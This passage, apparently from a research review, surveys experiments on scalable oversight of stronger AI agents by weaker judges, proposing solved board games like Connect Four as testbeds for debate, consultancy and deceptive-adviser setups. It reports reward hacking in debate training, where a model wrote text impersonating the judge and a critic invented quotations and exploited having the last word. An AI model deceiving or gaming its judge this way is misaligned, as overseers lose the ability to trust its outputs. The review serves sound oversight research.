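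These formulas assume independent positions. If the experimenter takes five positions from each of 89 games, and the overseer's verdicts within a game have a correlation of 0.5, the 445 positions carry only as much information as about 148 independent ones. The margin of error at 80% accuracy then grows from 3.7 to 6.4 percentage points. Recchia and colleagues had a similar problem with sentences that belonged to the same question. They repeatedly resampled whole groups of related items, rather than single items, and measured how much the score varied.

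Human experiments add variation between overseers, but variation between positions may matter more. In a statistical model fitted to the main experiment in *Confirmation bias*, questions varied about three times as much as participants did (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 on a log-odds scale). If board positions vary as much, giving each overseer a new set of positions will improve the estimate more than having extra people judge the same ones.

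## Building a real capability gap on a small board

In tic-tac-toe, it is hard to find an agent that knows more than its overseer. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had nine language models play 100 games each against a perfect opponent, so a draw was the best possible result. Gemini 3.1 Pro drew all 100, GPT-5.4 drew 96, and Gemini 3 Flash, which does worse on general benchmarks, drew 99. If one of these three models oversaw another, the overseer could work out nearly every answer alone and would hardly need an oversight protocol.

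The board has to be easy enough to solve but hard enough that players differ in skill. The experimenter can also handicap the overseer, for example by giving it a smaller network or less time. Each handicap causes a different kind of mistake, and some handicaps weaken the overseer's play without weakening its judgment.

### Flat, rising, flat

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses a very simple game, Counting-to-21, to measure how skill depends on general ability. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The game is a form of Nim, in which players take objects from piles. A player who brings the count to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win by answering each of the opponent's additions with one that brings the two to a total of five. The first player should therefore start with 1.

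Engels and colleagues described the rules to various language models and asked each to write a Python program that reads the moves so far and outputs the next one. The programs then played each other, and a program that crashed lost. Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

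Below a certain general rating, the models' programs were about equally bad. Above it, skill rose with general ability, then levelled off once the models had found the winning strategy. Engels and colleagues describe this with a piecewise-linear formula:

$$E_d(g)=\begin{cases}E_{d_1} & g\le g_1\\ E_{d_1}+\alpha(g-g_1) & g_1<g<g_2\\ E_{d_2} & g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

Here $g$ is a model's general rating and $E_d$ is its Elo at the game. Each point of $g$ between the thresholds $g_1$ and $g_2$ adds $\alpha$ points to $E_d$, and points outside that range add nothing.

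The rows below use invented values ($\alpha=3$, $g_1=1{,}150$ and $g_2=1{,}250$) to illustrate what this means for an oversight experiment. In each row, the agent's general rating is 100 points higher than the overseer's.

| Overseer's general rating | Agent's general rating | Gap at the game, in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1,050 | 1,150 | 0 |
| 1,150 | 1,250 | 300 |
| 1,200 | 1,300 | 150 |
| 1,300 | 1,400 | 0 |

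In the first row neither model can play, so the agent has no knowledge to offer. In the last row the overseer plays perfectly and needs no help. On a suitable board, at least part of the rising stretch lies between the overseer and the agent. The agent can play perfectly as long as the overseer does not.

Saturation also limits what an experimenter can learn by upgrading the agent. Once the agent plays perfectly, switching to a more capable model may make its arguments more persuasive, but cannot improve its knowledge of the board. To widen the knowledge gap, the experimenter has to weaken the overseer or move to a harder board.

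The fit was worse among the lower-rated models. Engels and colleagues suggest that Arena ratings partly reflect what people like in an answer, not only intelligence. Writing a program may also cause early saturation, since a model needs to find the rule only once for its program to play perfectly in every game. A model that chooses each move afresh has many more chances to make a mistake.

When experiments cover only part of the curve, as they often do, Engels and colleagues use the Akaike information criterion to choose between a straight line, a line with one plateau and a line with two. The criterion is $2(k-\ln\hat L)$, where $k$ is the number of fitted parameters and $\hat L$ is the likelihood of the data under the fit, and lower values are better. Each plateau adds one parameter, so it must raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to be selected. Testing only mid-range models will probably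 produce a straight line, which doesn't show where the ceiling is.

### What a larger network or more training adds

Neumann and Gros measured the rising part of the curve for AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a game with rotating quadrants. They used networks with hidden layers 4 to 256 neurons wide and trained each configuration six times. They calculated Elo ratings from matches among 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

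Multiplying the number of parameters by a fixed factor always added about the same number of Elo points. Since Elo is proportional to the logarithm of Bradley-Terry strength, this means that strength is a power of the number of parameters $N$. In Connect Four the exponent was 0.88, so the expected score of agent A against agent B is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+(N_B/N_A)^{0.88}}$$

An agent with ten times as many parameters as its opponent should score $1/(1+10^{-0.88})$, or about 88%, a lead of 352 Elo points. For training compute, the same formula holds with 0.55 in place of 0.88, so ten times the compute gives an expected score of about 78%, a lead of 220 points. A gap of 400 points requires roughly 14 times the parameters or 66 times the compute.

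Pentago's exponents, 0.87 and 0.55, were almost the same as Connect Four's, although a player may have up to 288 moves to choose from in Pentago and only seven in Connect Four. Neumann and Gros suggest that whole classes of games may have the same exponents.

The two exponents apply under different conditions. The parameter exponent applies when both agents have trained until they stop improving. When Neumann and Gros compared agents earlier in training, larger networks were still stronger, but each increase in size added less. The compute exponent applies to agents whose network is the best size for their compute budget. That size grows with compute to the power 0.62, so with ten times the compute, the best network has about four times the parameters. Neither exponent applies to a large network whose training is stopped halfway.

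In Connect Four, the trend breaks off when agents come within 10 Elo points of a player that uses Pons's solver, because larger networks then have little left to gain. A 10-point deficit corresponds to an expected score of 48.6% against perfect play. The weakest agent was almost 1,200 points below the solver and should score about one point per thousand games against it. Several agents never won a game against the solver and so had no finite rating. Connect Four therefore allows a large capability gap, provided that the overseer is near the bottom of this range.

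More parameters do not guarantee a stronger player. Neumann and Gros also tried Oware, in which players move seeds between pits, and their largest networks ended up weaker than smaller ones. They blame a training problem that may come from feeding the network whole numbers instead of zeros and ones. Experimenters should therefore play matches to confirm the gap before relying on it.

### What a weakened program gets wrong

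Two overseers with the same Elo can make very different mistakes. A small network probably does worst in unusual positions, since AlphaZero agents seem to learn positions in order of how often they occur. An agent stopped early in training has learned from its own games, so it has mostly seen weak play. It may know how to punish crude errors but play badly in positions that only arise from good play.

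Cutting the number of simulations per move reduces how far a player looks ahead but leaves its network unchanged. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) compares trained networks that use search with the same networks without it. On 13×13 Hex, the player with search scored 81% against the one without at 100 simulations per move, and over 99% at 800. In chess, it scored exactly 50% at every budget up to 1,600 simulations. In checkers, search made no difference up to 400 simulations but gave a score of 70% at 1,600. How much an overseer loses without search therefore depends heavily on the game and the network.

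The Hex results also show that a large gap doesn't require a strong agent. With search, the network easily beat a copy of itself that played without search, but it still lost every game to KataHex, a strong Hex engine.

A player that never looks ahead can still do fairly well in Connect Four. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* trains an image generator to draw the next move on a picture of the board. On 1,000 hard positions marked by Pons's solver, the generator's move kept the best available result 67.5% of the time. The generator turns noise into an image in steps, and reading the move after the first step raised the figure to 76.4%. A simple player that takes wins, blocks threats and otherwise prefers the centre scored 60.4%. An overseer built like the generator would favour moves that resemble those that tend to be good, without looking ahead to check them.

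Limiting computing time per move handicaps large networks more than limiting simulations does, because each simulation takes them longer. When Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four agents the same amount of computing per move, the smallest could run up to a hundred times as many simulations as the largest. Bigger networks still played better, but only up to a certain size, and that size was smaller when the agents had less computing per move.

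Neumann and Gros also made weak players out of the solver itself. They took the score $q$ that the solver gives each move and turned it into a probability of playing that move:

$$\pi(s,a)=\frac{e^{q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{q(s,b)/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ sets the player's strength. The player is perfect when $T$ is near zero and moves at random when $T$ is very high. The score $q$ is 42 minus the number of turns to the forced result, negated for a loss, so quick results have scores furthest from zero. Suppose $T=10$ and there are two legal moves, one winning and one losing. If both results are about four turns away, the player picks the losing move about once in 2,000 tries. If both are about 36 turns away, it picks the losing move 23% of the time. This resembles a beginner who sees immediate threats and misses distant ones.

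The method needs a solver that reports distances, so it would not work with the Hex solver that Boige and colleagues used. A weakened version of that solver would have to mix correct moves with random ones at a fixed rate.

A randomised solver makes random errors, whereas a person or a small network may misunderstand the same kind of position every time. A dishonest agent could learn to exploit such a misunderstanding. A randomised solver has none to exploit, so using one as the overseer in tests may make a protocol look safer than it is.

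### People and the clock

In many proposals, the overseer is a novice human. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, compared human moves with exact values in chess positions with at most six pieces. Computers have solved all of these positions by working backwards and stored the results in tables. The data covered 24.6 million positions from amateur online games and 880,000 from tournaments between the world's best players. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the exact value.

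The best guide to difficulty was a position's *blunder potential* $\beta$, the share of legal moves that are blunders. Anderson and colleagues found that the blunder rate roughly follows

$$\frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta}$$

which is what happens if a player is $c$ times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The best fit was $c\approx15$ for the amateurs and $c\approx100$ for the tournament players.

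When 40% of the available moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of 4.3% for amateurs and 0.7% for tournament players. When 80% are blunders, the rates are 21% and 3.8%. The gap between the same two groups grows from under 4 percentage points to 17. Part of the gap may come from time limits, since most of the amateur games were extremely fast.

Among the amateurs, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased errors more than a drop of 600 rating points did. An experimenter can therefore change the overseer's error rate substantially by choosing different positions, perhaps more than by recruiting different people. In a few common positions, the stronger players even blundered more often than the weaker ones, although the stronger players had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up.

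In games with three minutes per player, the blunder rate was almost flat while more than about ten seconds remained, then rose steeply as the clock ran out. Extra time helped stronger players proportionally more. Moderate time limits may therefore do little to weaken an overseer, but all these games were fast, so we cannot infer from them how much half an hour of thought would help.

Players who spent longer on a move also blundered more, probably because they slowed down for difficult positions. An experimenter therefore has to assign time limits at random to learn their effect, because comparing players who chose how long to think would give the wrong answer.

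### Hiding part of the board

An overseer can also be weak because it lacks information. In the debates that Engels and colleagues ran, for instance, the judge did not see the source article. In Connect Four, the experimenter could hide two columns of the board from the overseer but not from the agent.

An overseer who cannot see some of the columns may still reason as well as the agent. If an honest agent tells it what the hidden columns contain, the gap closes at once, whereas a novice who sees the whole board may still be lost after a long explanation. Hidden cells therefore test whether a protocol gets truthful reports from an agent, but are less useful for testing whether an overseer can follow reasoning that is too hard for it.

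Hidden columns also change what counts as a good verdict, because several complete boards fit what the overseer can see, and a claim may be true on some and false on others. An overseer who says a claim is 70% likely may have judged perfectly even if it turns out to be false. Each Connect Four column can be filled in 127 ways, so two hidden columns allow at most 16,129 arrangements, and disc counts rule out some of these. Pons's solver solves each one in less than a second, so an experimenter can calculate the fraction where the claim is true and compare the overseer's probability with it.

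### Language models at the board

Language models are the most convenient overseers because they can both play and read arguments. Their skill varies widely from one solved game to another. Rada and Lisý found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 chose a correct move every time in Nim, where a short calculation on the pile sizes gives the correct move. In Connect Four, the same three models beat a random player in every game but won none of their 30 games against a moderately strong search program. On average, they lost after about ten moves of their own, while a perfectly played game lasts 41 moves, counting both players.

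With ten games per model, these results are still compatible with a true win rate of up to 28%. Rada and Lisý also reported only whole-game results, because they considered Connect Four too large to score single moves easily. Pons's solver could have scored each move and shown which ones lost the games.

Several studies describe the mistakes that language models make. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) found that models' planning was short-sighted in four-in-a-row. The study had 27 models play on a 4×9 board and used 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 of them to reconstruct the lines of play they had considered.

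Older models often made simpler mistakes. In *GTBench* (2024), a third of GPT-4's errors involved missing an immediate win or loss, and 45% were moves that did not fit its own reasonable plan. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* (2024) found that in simple grid games, including Connect Four, models often had more trouble blocking an opponent's win than completing their own. In one set of games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 9% of its chances to win and 20% of its chances to block when given the board as a list. When the board was drawn in text characters, it missed 21% and 28%.

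An overseer with this last weakness is too weak for most experiments, because a debate over a line of play helps only if the overseer can read the position at the end of it. The experimenter should first check that the overseer can do this, and should also check that it plays better than chance. Language models can fail the second check. In the *Legal Is Not Good* benchmark (2026), two small language models lost to a random player at a new strategy game even when the program offered them only legal moves.

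Disguising the game is another way to handicap a language model, and it leaves the answer key valid. Rada and Lisý presented tic-tac-toe as a game of picking numbers from 6 to 14, in which the first player to hold three that add up to 30 wins. The numbers fit on a 3×3 grid whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 30, so every position has a counterpart on the ordinary board. GPT-5 nano's share of correct moves fell from 88% to 79%, and GPT-OSS 120B's fell from 90% to 78%. But three of the other four models did better on the disguised game and the fourth did equally well, so an experimenter cannot assume that an unfamiliar presentation weakens the overseer.

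Access to tools can remove the gap. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), a language model writes a program that simulates the game, and a search algorithm uses the program to choose moves. This combination won all 200 Connect Four games against Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly, only three by forfeit. In tic-tac-toe, 195 of 200 games were draws. An overseer that can run code might write its own Connect Four solver, so the experimenter has to decide in advance which tools to allow.

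Language models are also improving quickly. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generated 50 new two-player card games with betting and solved 27 of them. Because players hide their cards, the solution is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In the solved games, 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions had zero regret. An overseer that was clearly too weak for a game last year may soon need no help with it.

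Harder games separated the models more clearly. On the easiest third, the leading models made zero-regret decisions 98% of the time and the weakest models 89%. On the hardest third, the figures were 93% and 69%, although Shadarevian and colleagues could score the leading models on only two of those 16 games. The eight hardest games in the set produced the widest gaps in winnings, 1.7 times as wide as the average, but the hardest games are too large to solve on one machine, so an experimenter who wants the largest possible gap will be limited by what the solver can handle.

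### Playing badly and judging badly

An overseer has to accept or reject claims, and a strong player can be bad at this. Neumann and Gros's largest agents, for instance, played almost perfectly but judged random positions hardly better than small agents did. A player only needs to rank its moves correctly, which search can help with, but a judge has to know the value of the position.

An experimenter could make a weak overseer for a Hex agent by copying the agent and switching off the copy's search. The copy may lose 99 games in 100 to the agent. But if both report their network's value estimate, they give the same answer for every position, so the overseer will accept all of the agent's claims, including the false ones. Their judgments differ only if the agent bases its claims on its search.

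The randomised solver has the opposite problem. It plays very badly at a high temperature, but it still has the exact value of every position, so it could judge every claim correctly. To make it a weak judge, the experimenter has to add errors to its verdicts as well as its moves.

| Handicap | Effect on play | Effect on judging alone |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | weaker | weaker on positions from real games, little change on random ones |
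| Less training | weaker | probably weaker, needs measuring |
| Fewer simulations | weaker in some games | none if the overseer reports its network's own estimate |
| Randomised solver | as weak as desired | none unless the verdicts are randomised too |
| Hidden cells | weaker | weaker until someone reveals the cells |

Human judgment must be measured separately for the same reason. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compares predictions of a game's payoff with approximate values for optimal play. People's predictions were close enough to count as correct 69% of the time, against 91% for a tree search and 57% for a random baseline. The people judged whole games, so their accuracy on single positions could be higher or lower.

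A model's general ability is no substitute for measuring its skill as a judge or debater. In a debate experiment, Engels and colleagues rated each language model separately in the two roles, using 20 questions from each of four datasets. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at persuading a judge. Engels and colleagues had expected no improvement in debating because the two sides work against each other. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, judging hardly improved with general ability either. Using a more capable debater may therefore widen the gap in general ability without changing the experiment much.

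Before testing a protocol, the experimenter can give the agent and the overseer the same solved positions and measure how often each one's moves preserve the exact value and how often each judges claims correctly without help. Suppose the agent scores 99% on moves and 97% on claims. An overseer that scores 95% on moves and 60% on claims would need to gain 37 points to judge claims as well as the agent, so a protocol has room to help it. An overseer that scores 60% on moves and 95% on claims would look weaker in match results, but it already judges claims almost as well as the agent, so no protocol could improve it by much.

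## Experiments that put an overseer to the test

No published experiment appears to have scored overseers on solved Hex, Go or Connect Four. Researchers have instead tested overseers on chess, partly hidden images, program code, logic puzzles and mathematics. They took the right answers from engine evaluations, image labels, test cases and answer sheets, which are all less certain or less informative than a solver.

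### Chess advisers who may be lying

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes building chess programs, called oracles, that only give advice. A friendly oracle's advice is meant to help the player win, while an anti-aligned oracle recommends bad moves that look good, to make the player lose. The player gets one of the two at random and knows only the odds. Miller and colleagues set the odds so that a player who always follows the advice does worse than one who always ignores it.

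At first, all the participants would be programs trained by self-play, as AlphaZero was. The oracles would be stronger than the player because they have more computing power. The opponent would be about as strong as the unaided player, so any advantage would have to come from the advice. To check whether the player uses the advice, the experimenter could have it choose a move before it receives any, then allow it only to keep that move or switch to a recommended one.

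The main result would be the lowest probability of the oracle being friendly at which the player still follows its advice. A threshold of 40% would be a worse sign for oversight than one of 20%. But a player may also follow advice because it doesn't know the answer itself. In an example from the paper, a prize lies behind one of $N$ doors and only the oracle knows which. A player with no idea where the prize is should take the advice whenever the oracle is friendly with probability above $1/N$.

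A solver can identify such cases. In the ARENA position described earlier, where only one of five moves wins, someone who would otherwise move at random should follow any oracle that is friendly more than 20% of the time. An experimenter with a solver can calculate this threshold for every position and check whether the player does better than they would by always following the oracle.

Miller and colleagues also point out that a friendly oracle must be convincing as well as right. Perfect play in chess endgames often looks strange to people, and the anti-aligned oracle can repeat anything the friendly one says. An oracle cannot work out from exact values alone which good move a player will find convincing, so a solver by itself would make a poor adviser.

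### Two games of Deception Chess

In 2023, volunteers tried a similar experiment with human advisers, called "Deception Chess". A weak player faces an opponent who would normally win and consults three advisers who are stronger than the opponent. One is honest, and the other two secretly want the player to lose. The advisers can't use chess programs, and everyone discusses the moves in a shared chat. The organiser arranged only two games, both against chess bots.

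In the first game, the player had a rating of very roughly 800 to 900, the bot perhaps 1,200 to 1,300, and the advisers about 1,500 to 1,600. The player won after two and a half hours. By the end, though, the player was 70% confident that one of the deceptive advisers was the honest one. The honest adviser had recommended a queen move that was a mistake, and a deceptive adviser had talked the player out of it. Later the player rejected a good pawn advance because it looked like a trick.

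The second player was new to chess, and the advisers had online ratings of about 1,900. The player lost, and the decisive mistake was capturing a rook and leaving the queen to be taken. The honest adviser had called the move a horrible blunder, but time was running out and the player followed a deceptive adviser. Afterwards, the player was sure that this adviser had been lying. On learning that there had been two liars, the player identified the other one with 90% confidence.

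One player trusted the wrong adviser and won, while the other identified both liars and lost. The result of a game is a poor measure of how well someone judges advice, because it also depends on the opponent's mistakes and the clock. Two games are also far too few, since one win in two is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 1% to 99%.

Connect Four would give much more information per game. If each of three advisers recommends a move on each of the player's 20 turns, the solver can grade 60 recommendations. It can also distinguish a deceptive adviser's good moves from an honest adviser's mistakes. The rules take a minute to learn, whereas the second chess player misread the notation and so made at least one wrong move. However, Connect Four involves less of the general strategic talk that filled the second chess game. The advisers in that game could rarely discuss more than a move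 or two ahead, because the player could not follow, and the honest one found it hard to justify advice from general principles.

In a related exercise, readers of an online post saw one chess position and could question two advisers, one honest and one deceptive. One reader questioned both at length, even pretending to be about to ignore them, and then chose the deceptive adviser's move with about 75% confidence. The honest adviser's move led to an evaluation of +2 for White, while the move the reader chose led to −2. Questioning the advisers had made the reader much more confident than in a version without questions. The reader could not see why the chosen line lost, even after following it for 12 plies.

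That exercise involved one reader and one position, and it relied on an evaluation instead of a proof. With a solver that reports how many moves the winning side needs, an experimenter could repeat it on hundreds of positions and sort them by that number. The results would show how many moves away a loss can be before questioning the advisers stops helping.

### Weak labels for chess puzzles

An overseer can also label the data used to train a stronger model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using chess puzzles among other tasks. They trained a small language model on correct solutions and had it label new examples, some of them incorrectly. They then trained a much larger model on these labels. The large model might copy the mistakes or use what it already knew about chess to do better than the small model.

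Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{large model trained on weak labels}-\text{small model}}{\text{large model trained on correct labels}-\text{small model}}$$

Each term is a score on the same test. Suppose the small model scores 40%, and the large model scores 80% when it learns from correct labels and 50% when it learns from the small model's labels. The large model has then recovered a quarter of the gap.

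The large models consistently outperformed their teachers. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a training term that rewarded confident predictions. On chess puzzles, *bootstrapping*, in which the small model teaches a slightly larger one and so on up to the largest, worked better than that method. No method worked well on every task, and models trained only on weak labels still performed substantially worse than models trained on correct ones.

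Burns and colleagues warn that the tasks may have been artificially easy for their models, which had already been trained on text by competent people. An AlphaZero-style network that learns a board game from scratch is not trained on such text, but it also starts with no knowledge for weak labels to bring out, so the experimenter would first have to train it by self-play. A solver could then check every label and every answer, and show whether the large network repeats its teacher's particular mistakes or makes new ones. The solver could do this for any position, whereas chess puzzles are selected for their striking solutions.

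### Perfect debaters and a weak classifier

Alongside their theory, Irving and colleagues tested debate in an experiment where agents revealed parts of an image to a judge that could not see the rest. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with agents that make the best possible choices against that judge.

The judge, a small neural network, saw only four of the 36 cells in each picture and had to say which digit, item of clothing or object the picture showed. In consultancy, one agent named a class and revealed the four cells that best supported it. In debate, one agent named a class and the two agents took turns revealing cells, with the second trying to lower the judge's confidence in that class. There are only 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36, so a program can work out the best choices for both sides.

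The judge had learned from randomly chosen cells and did not change during the experiment. To vary the agents' strength, the experimenters had them choose at random among their best few options, or among all of them. Stronger consultants named the correct class less often, and accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points across six datasets between random and perfect choices. The perfect consultant could find rare combinations of cells that misled the judge. Accuracy in debate hardly changed with agent strength, and with perfect agents it was 4.8 to 22.9 points higher than in consultancy.

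But debate did little better than no strategy at all. Debate between equally strong agents never beat the judge's average opinion over all possible sets of four cells by more than 2.9 points. The second debater mainly prevented the first from exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

When the experimenters trained the judge on the evidence the agents actually chose, debate lost its advantage. On handwritten digits, a trained judge that was also given the agent's claim had an accuracy of 94.4% in consultancy and 93.3% to 94.1% in the two-turn debates. This judge mostly accepted the agent's claim. This worked because the judge had learned to reject the false claims it could detect, which gave the agent an incentive to name the correct class.

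The agents in this experiment play exactly, but the right answer is an image label. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, a network given whole pictures agreed with the labels only 71% of the time. A solver would remove this uncertainty. In theory, debate helps mainly when the judge can't do the calculations, as in Connect Four. The image judge lacks evidence instead, so the result for trained judges may not carry over to board games.

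### Code and logic puzzles

The judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could also see the whole problem. A stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution, and another copy of the same model, the critic, decided whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems, graded by test cases, and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, graded against hidden solutions.

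The table shows how much debate improved on consultancy. The score is *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 score for correct solutions and the F1 score for incorrect ones, so a judge who always agrees scores badly. The last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Gain from debate, in points | Checked, in consultancy | Checked, in debate |
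|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and debate cut the judge's rate of accepting them by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. The gain in the first row falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, because the judge then does better in consultancy. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

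A single critique worked as well as a full debate. When Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the critic's opening statement, the judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time.

How much a single critique helps a judge may depend on the task. A critic of a program can name an input on which the program fails, and the judge can trace that one case. A critic in Connect Four can name the reply that refutes a move, but if the resulting win takes another 15 plies, a weak judge may not recognise the reply as a refutation. A single critique should therefore be enough for nearby losses and less useful for distant ones. An experimenter can test this with a solver that reports how many plies away each loss is.

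### Adding a critic or making it stronger

Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, tested what happens when the agents try harder to win. It used *best-of-n*, in which a model writes many answers and keeps the one that the judge rates highest. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 replies to every critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500. The main experiment covered 28 questions from programming, formal mathematical proofs and an older set of ARC puzzles.

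Without a critic, selecting the solutions that the weak judge rated highest made answers to the programming questions less accurate, even though the judge accepted more of them. The same selection made answers to the ARC puzzles about 20 points more accurate. Adding a critic prevented the drop in accuracy on the programming questions. Choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference. Replies to the critic helped on the programming questions and ARC puzzles but hurt on the formal proofs, where giving the proposer more time to think worked better.

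Arcadia Alignment used too few questions to rule out a small benefit from stronger critics. This would be much easier to study on a solved board. A Connect Four move has at most seven replies, and a solver identifies the ones that refute it, so the experimenter can compare an ordinary critic with a perfect one without generating thousands of critiques. Finding the critique that best *persuades* the judge would still take some trial and error, because a solver doesn't predict how the judge will respond.

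### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The right answers came from a set of 100 pairs of statements written by the researchers. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

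Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy made no significant difference, with 51.3% correct before and 48.8% after. However, participants in the debate condition started below chance. If they had guessed at random, they would have reached 50%, so more than half of the 16-point gain could have come from doubting a false belief without recognising the true one.

Nobody has a firm belief about who is winning in an unfamiliar Connect Four position. An experimenter could choose positions that people working alone judge correctly about half the time, and any improvement in accuracy after a debate would mean that the debate had helped them find the truth. But Connect Four would not be useful for studying how debate corrects false beliefs, which was the purpose of the experiment by Carro and colleagues.

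Language models gave mixed results as judges. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but may have lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4, from 85% to 79%. Both models answered most questions correctly before the debate, so the debaters had little to add. Combining several people's verdicts by weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Groups of language models showed no such improvement. When copies of the same model discussed a question, a minority with the right answer yielded to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one.

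### Agents that may change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets models concede, whereas debaters normally have to defend their side to the end. Two models that disagree look for the source of their disagreement, and after each exchange either may adopt the other's answer. A weak judge then rules on any disagreement that remains. On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate.

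Simple arithmetic explains much of the difference. Suppose a judge accepts any answer the two models agree on, and guesses when they still disagree. The judge's accuracy is then

$$P(\text{both right})+\tfrac12\,P(\text{still disagree})$$

In debate the models always disagree, so this judge scores 50%, close to what Jiang and colleagues measured. If the models can concede, and they end up both right 40% of the time, both wrong 20% of the time and in disagreement 40% of the time, the same judge scores 60% without understanding any of the arguments.

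Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes both models are honestly trying to find the truth. A deceptive model could refuse to concede, or persuade an honest one to accept a false answer. On a solved board, the experimenter could instruct one model to deceive the other and count how often they agree on a losing move. This count matters because an overseer who trusts agreement has no protection against a shared error.

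### Training against the judge

All these experiments with language models as debaters used finished models. The original proposal was to *train* models on debates, which gives them a lasting incentive to find the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this with competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

One model solved each problem as Alice and criticised the solution as Bob. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If it sided with Alice six times, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The judge did not learn during training, and the rewards did not depend on the correct answers. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained Alice without Bob, and directly on the correct answers.

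Without Bob, Alice learned to cheat by writing text that pretended to come from the judge or the opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained such text. The judge's approval rose while the solutions got worse. With Bob, Alice did not develop this behaviour, and the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely correlated with the truth as at the start.

The best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered 45% of the gap by the measure Burns and colleagues used. The gain of two percentage points is small, but after the peak, accuracy fell without Bob and stayed level with him. That difference matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

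Bob also learned some bad habits. In one version, Kenton and colleagues told him to confirm correct solutions, but he received more reward when the judge rejected them, and late in training he rarely did so. In early runs he won nearly every debate by writing at great length, so they limited him to 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by allowing it no reasoning and only a very short answer, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable, and she learned to write solutions nearly as accurate as those she wrote after training with the normal judge and no reply.

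Another team trained smaller models on easier mathematics problems, and the critic learned to exploit the judge. When the critic had the last word, it would first agree with the solution, then denounce it once the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The solutions still kept improving, apparently because a correct solution remained the proposer's best strategy even when the judge was likely to reject it.

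Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob using the correct answers. He soon learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. An agent playing a board game would have less difficulty with this, because it can demonstrate a refutation by playing it and can't misquote a position that the judge can see. Allowing the agents to write comments as well would make bluffing possible again, so an experimenter could compare debates with and without comments.

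Kenton and colleagues checked only Alice's final answers, but a right answer can rest on faulty reasoning. In a game, a solver can also check every move in the line that an agent offers as proof.

### A solved-board experiment from existing parts

All the parts for an experiment on Connect Four already exist. Pons's solver can score any position, ARENA's set supplies positions where the choice of move matters, and an AlphaZero-style network can serve as the agent. The overseer could be a language model with no access to code. Before the main test, the experimenter should confirm that the overseer reliably recognises four in a row but judges the ARENA positions only slightly better than chance.

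The experimenter draws 1,000 positions, leaving out mirror images and any position with an immediate win or threat. In each position, the solver finds a move that keeps the best available result and a move that gives it up. If several moves give it up, the experimenter uses the one the agent's network rates highest, because it is likely to look plausible. In separate trials, the agent claims that each of the two moves keeps the best result. This gives 1,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones, so an overseer who always agrees will score 50%.

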